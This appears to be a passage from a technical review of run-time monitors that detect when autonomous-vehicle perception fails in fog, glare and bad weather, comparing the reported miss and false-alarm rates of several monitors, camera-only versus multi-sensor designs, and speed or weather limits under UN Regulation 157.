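A run-time monitor estimates whether perception is failing, without a correct answer to compare against. Tesla's degradation software is an example already in use. Researchers judge a monitor by the share of failures it misses, how often it gives a false alarm when perception is working, and how early it warns.

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026, *TRIM*) built a monitor that summarises the internal activity of a lidar detector over several scans. They tested it on 6,019 scans from real drives. In 918 of these, the detector had missed at least one road user within 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side. The last column below is calculated from their reported rates.

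| Scans with a miss that the monitor caught | Good scans with a false alarm | False share of all alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 24% | 73% |
| 80% | 50% | 78% |
| 95% | 76% | 82% |

At the strictest setting, the alarm would be on for nearly four-fifths of the drive, and a driver would soon ignore it. The task may be harder than necessary because it includes every missed object in that area, even those that pose no danger.

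The detector's own confidence was worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because scenes with a missed object tend to contain more objects, at least one of which gets a high score. Confidence can also be misleading for a single object. In a night image from Li and colleagues' study of detectors' weather limits, a detector labelled a train as a bus with a confidence of 0.999.

### How much warning a monitor can give

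AUROC, a common score for monitors, is the probability that a monitor gives a random failure a higher alarm score than a random good moment, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One version of the TRIM monitor scored 0.692 for misses in the current scan and 0.668 for misses 2.5 seconds later. The small drop is encouraging, but the detector may already have been missing some of the objects it missed later. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, reached an AUROC of 0.833 when predicting serious driving failures two seconds ahead in a simulator.

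At 45 mph, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes itself needs a warning 1.9 seconds before impact, while a human driver with a two-second reaction time needs 3.4 seconds. A warning of 2.5 seconds is therefore long enough only for the car that brakes itself, so these monitors suit such systems better than ones that hand control to a driver.

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) monitors the image instead of the detector. A network estimates the severity *s* of twelve problems, each from 0 to 1, and the health score is the product of (1 − s)ʷ across all twelve. The weight *w* is 1.65 for glare and 1.30 for fog, so glare with a severity of 0.3 lowers the score from 1 to 0.56, which counts as critical, while equally severe fog lowers it to 0.63, which counts as degraded.

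On average, Aher's monitor gave a warning 0.47 severity units before an object detector failed. How much time that leaves depends on how fast conditions change. It is nearly five minutes if fog thickens steadily from nothing to full severity over ten minutes, but only about a quarter of a second if a car turns into the sun in half a second.

### Why a monitor can fail along with the detector

If fog removes every trace of a truck from an image, a monitor that uses the same image can't detect the truck either. It can still detect the fog, but not whether the fog hides anything. A monitor trained on the same roads as the detector may also have the same gaps.

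Two studies found this weakness in fog. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tested an alarm for a driving model that explains its plans in words. The alarm sounded when a disturbance changed the explanation. It caught 76.5% of large path errors in light fog but only 60% in heavy fog, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2%. The test compared each foggy image with a clean copy, which a car on the road doesn't have.

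The monitor in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) adjusts a detector's score threshold to suit the image, which improved detection in noisy and blurred images. In fog, the monitor set the threshold too low, and the extra false detections outweighed the extra objects found. Detection in fog was slightly worse than with the threshold left alone, even when the monitor's training had included fog.

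Access to a network's internal activity may not improve a monitor. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani (2026) found that a monitor using a planning network's internals scored an AUROC of 0.868 for large path errors, while one using only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. An outside company could therefore build a good monitor without access to the network's internals.

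A monitor that checks perception's output over time can help catch failures during brief glare. In a simulated case in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a car turned into a low sun that saturated its camera for about 1.5 seconds. A nearby pedestrian vanished from the list of objects without leaving the monitored area, and the monitor flagged a failure. Overall, it caught 29 of 31 such failures. But it would miss a pedestrian who first came into view during the glare, because it would have no earlier detection to compare.

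That monitor gave no false alarms in 100 normal runs. With so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% of runs, which would be far too high if each alarm caused hard braking.

None of these monitors would have corrected Waymo's response to the flood in San Antonio, because its software had already flagged the water as possibly impassable.

### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

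One argument for using only cameras is that people drive mainly by sight. Roads, signs and brake lights are designed for human eyes, so a camera should in principle capture what a driver needs. Each additional sensor costs money and needs mounting, calibration, cleaning and computing power. Its readings can also conflict with the camera's, and software must then select which to use.

The comparison with human drivers is weaker in bad weather, because people also crash in fog and glare. The argument for adding radar or lidar is that they fail in different conditions from cameras.

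Conflicting sensor readings are a problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that in fog a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles and each mistake 0.5% of harmless objects for obstacles, and that their errors are independent.

| When the car brakes | Obstacles missed | Harmless objects that cause braking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera alone reports an obstacle | 10% | 0.5% |
| Either sensor reports one | 1% | 1% |
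| Both sensors report one | 19% | 0.0025% |

Compared with using the camera alone, accepting either sensor's report cuts missed obstacles to a tenth but doubles false braking. Requiring both sensors to agree almost eliminates false braking but nearly doubles missed obstacles. Learned fusion can combine the sensor data less crudely, but there is still a trade-off between missed obstacles and false braking.

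The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If 4% of obstacles appear in storms so heavy that neither sensor can detect them, the car will miss at least 4% under any rule, not 1%.

The measurements of how much sensor signal survives in dust, fog and rain support combining different types of sensor, but they don't show how many crashes an extra sensor prevents. A fair test would run the same software in the same fog with and without radar, and count both missed obstacles and false braking.

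Using several sensors well also requires judging which one to trust. The general-purpose models that Yan and colleagues tested did this badly, but they were not built for sensor fusion, so a dedicated system may do better.

More sensors also don't help if the software mishandles what they detect, as Uber's did in Tempe. The argument for a second type of sensor is strongest for driverless cars, which have no human to take over when the camera image fails.

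### Slowing down or leaving the road

A car can also respond to bad weather by driving more slowly or not at all. The contract example gives a speed limit for any detection range. With half a second to react, braking at 7 metres per second squared and a 5 m distance error, the car can stop in time if

0.5v + v²/14 + 5 ≤ detection range in metres

| Detection range | Highest safe speed |
| --- | --- |
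| 100 m | 74 mph |
| 50 m | 49 mph |
| 25 m | 30 mph |

These speeds are based on dry-road braking, so they are too high for a wet road. Using them also requires the car to determine its current detection range, which is the same problem that monitors face.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 automated lane-keeping. It requires manufacturers to have strategies for conditions that shorten the detection range, such as preventing the driver from switching the system on, handing control back, or slowing down. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car must stop itself, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the request. The regulation sets no visibility limit for fog or glare, so manufacturers propose their own strategies and the approval authority assesses them.

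The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations, and companies there mostly define their own operational design domains. Waymo restricted its own domain as an interim remedy for flooded roads. Its filing with NHTSA gives no rainfall threshold, so outsiders can't check whether the restriction should have applied on a particular day.

A single legal weather limit, such as 100 m visibility, would be too strict for some cars and too lax for others, because each detector has its own weather boundary. Li and colleagues found that a shared boundary gave wrong predictions 12.3% of the time, even when adjusted for each detector's overall quality, compared with about 1% for a detector's own boundary. Detectors therefore differ in which weather harms them as well as in how much.

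Weather limits also reduce service time. Suppose a city has five days of dangerous fog a year, and forecasts predict four of them but also give 20 false warnings. A fleet that parks on every warning loses 24 days, or 6.6% of the year, and still drives on one dangerous day. People who can't get a robotaxi may drive themselves in the same fog, so parking the fleet prevents its own crashes but doesn't necessarily remove the risk to its customers.

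Glare is harder to exclude with weather limits than fog because it occurs on clear days. In Phoenix around the equinox, the sun is less than 10 degrees above the horizon for about 50 minutes after sunrise and again before sunset. A ban on driving at those times would stop service for part of the rush hour on every clear day. Routing cars away from roads that point at the sun would restrict service less, but a car may still have to turn toward the sun.
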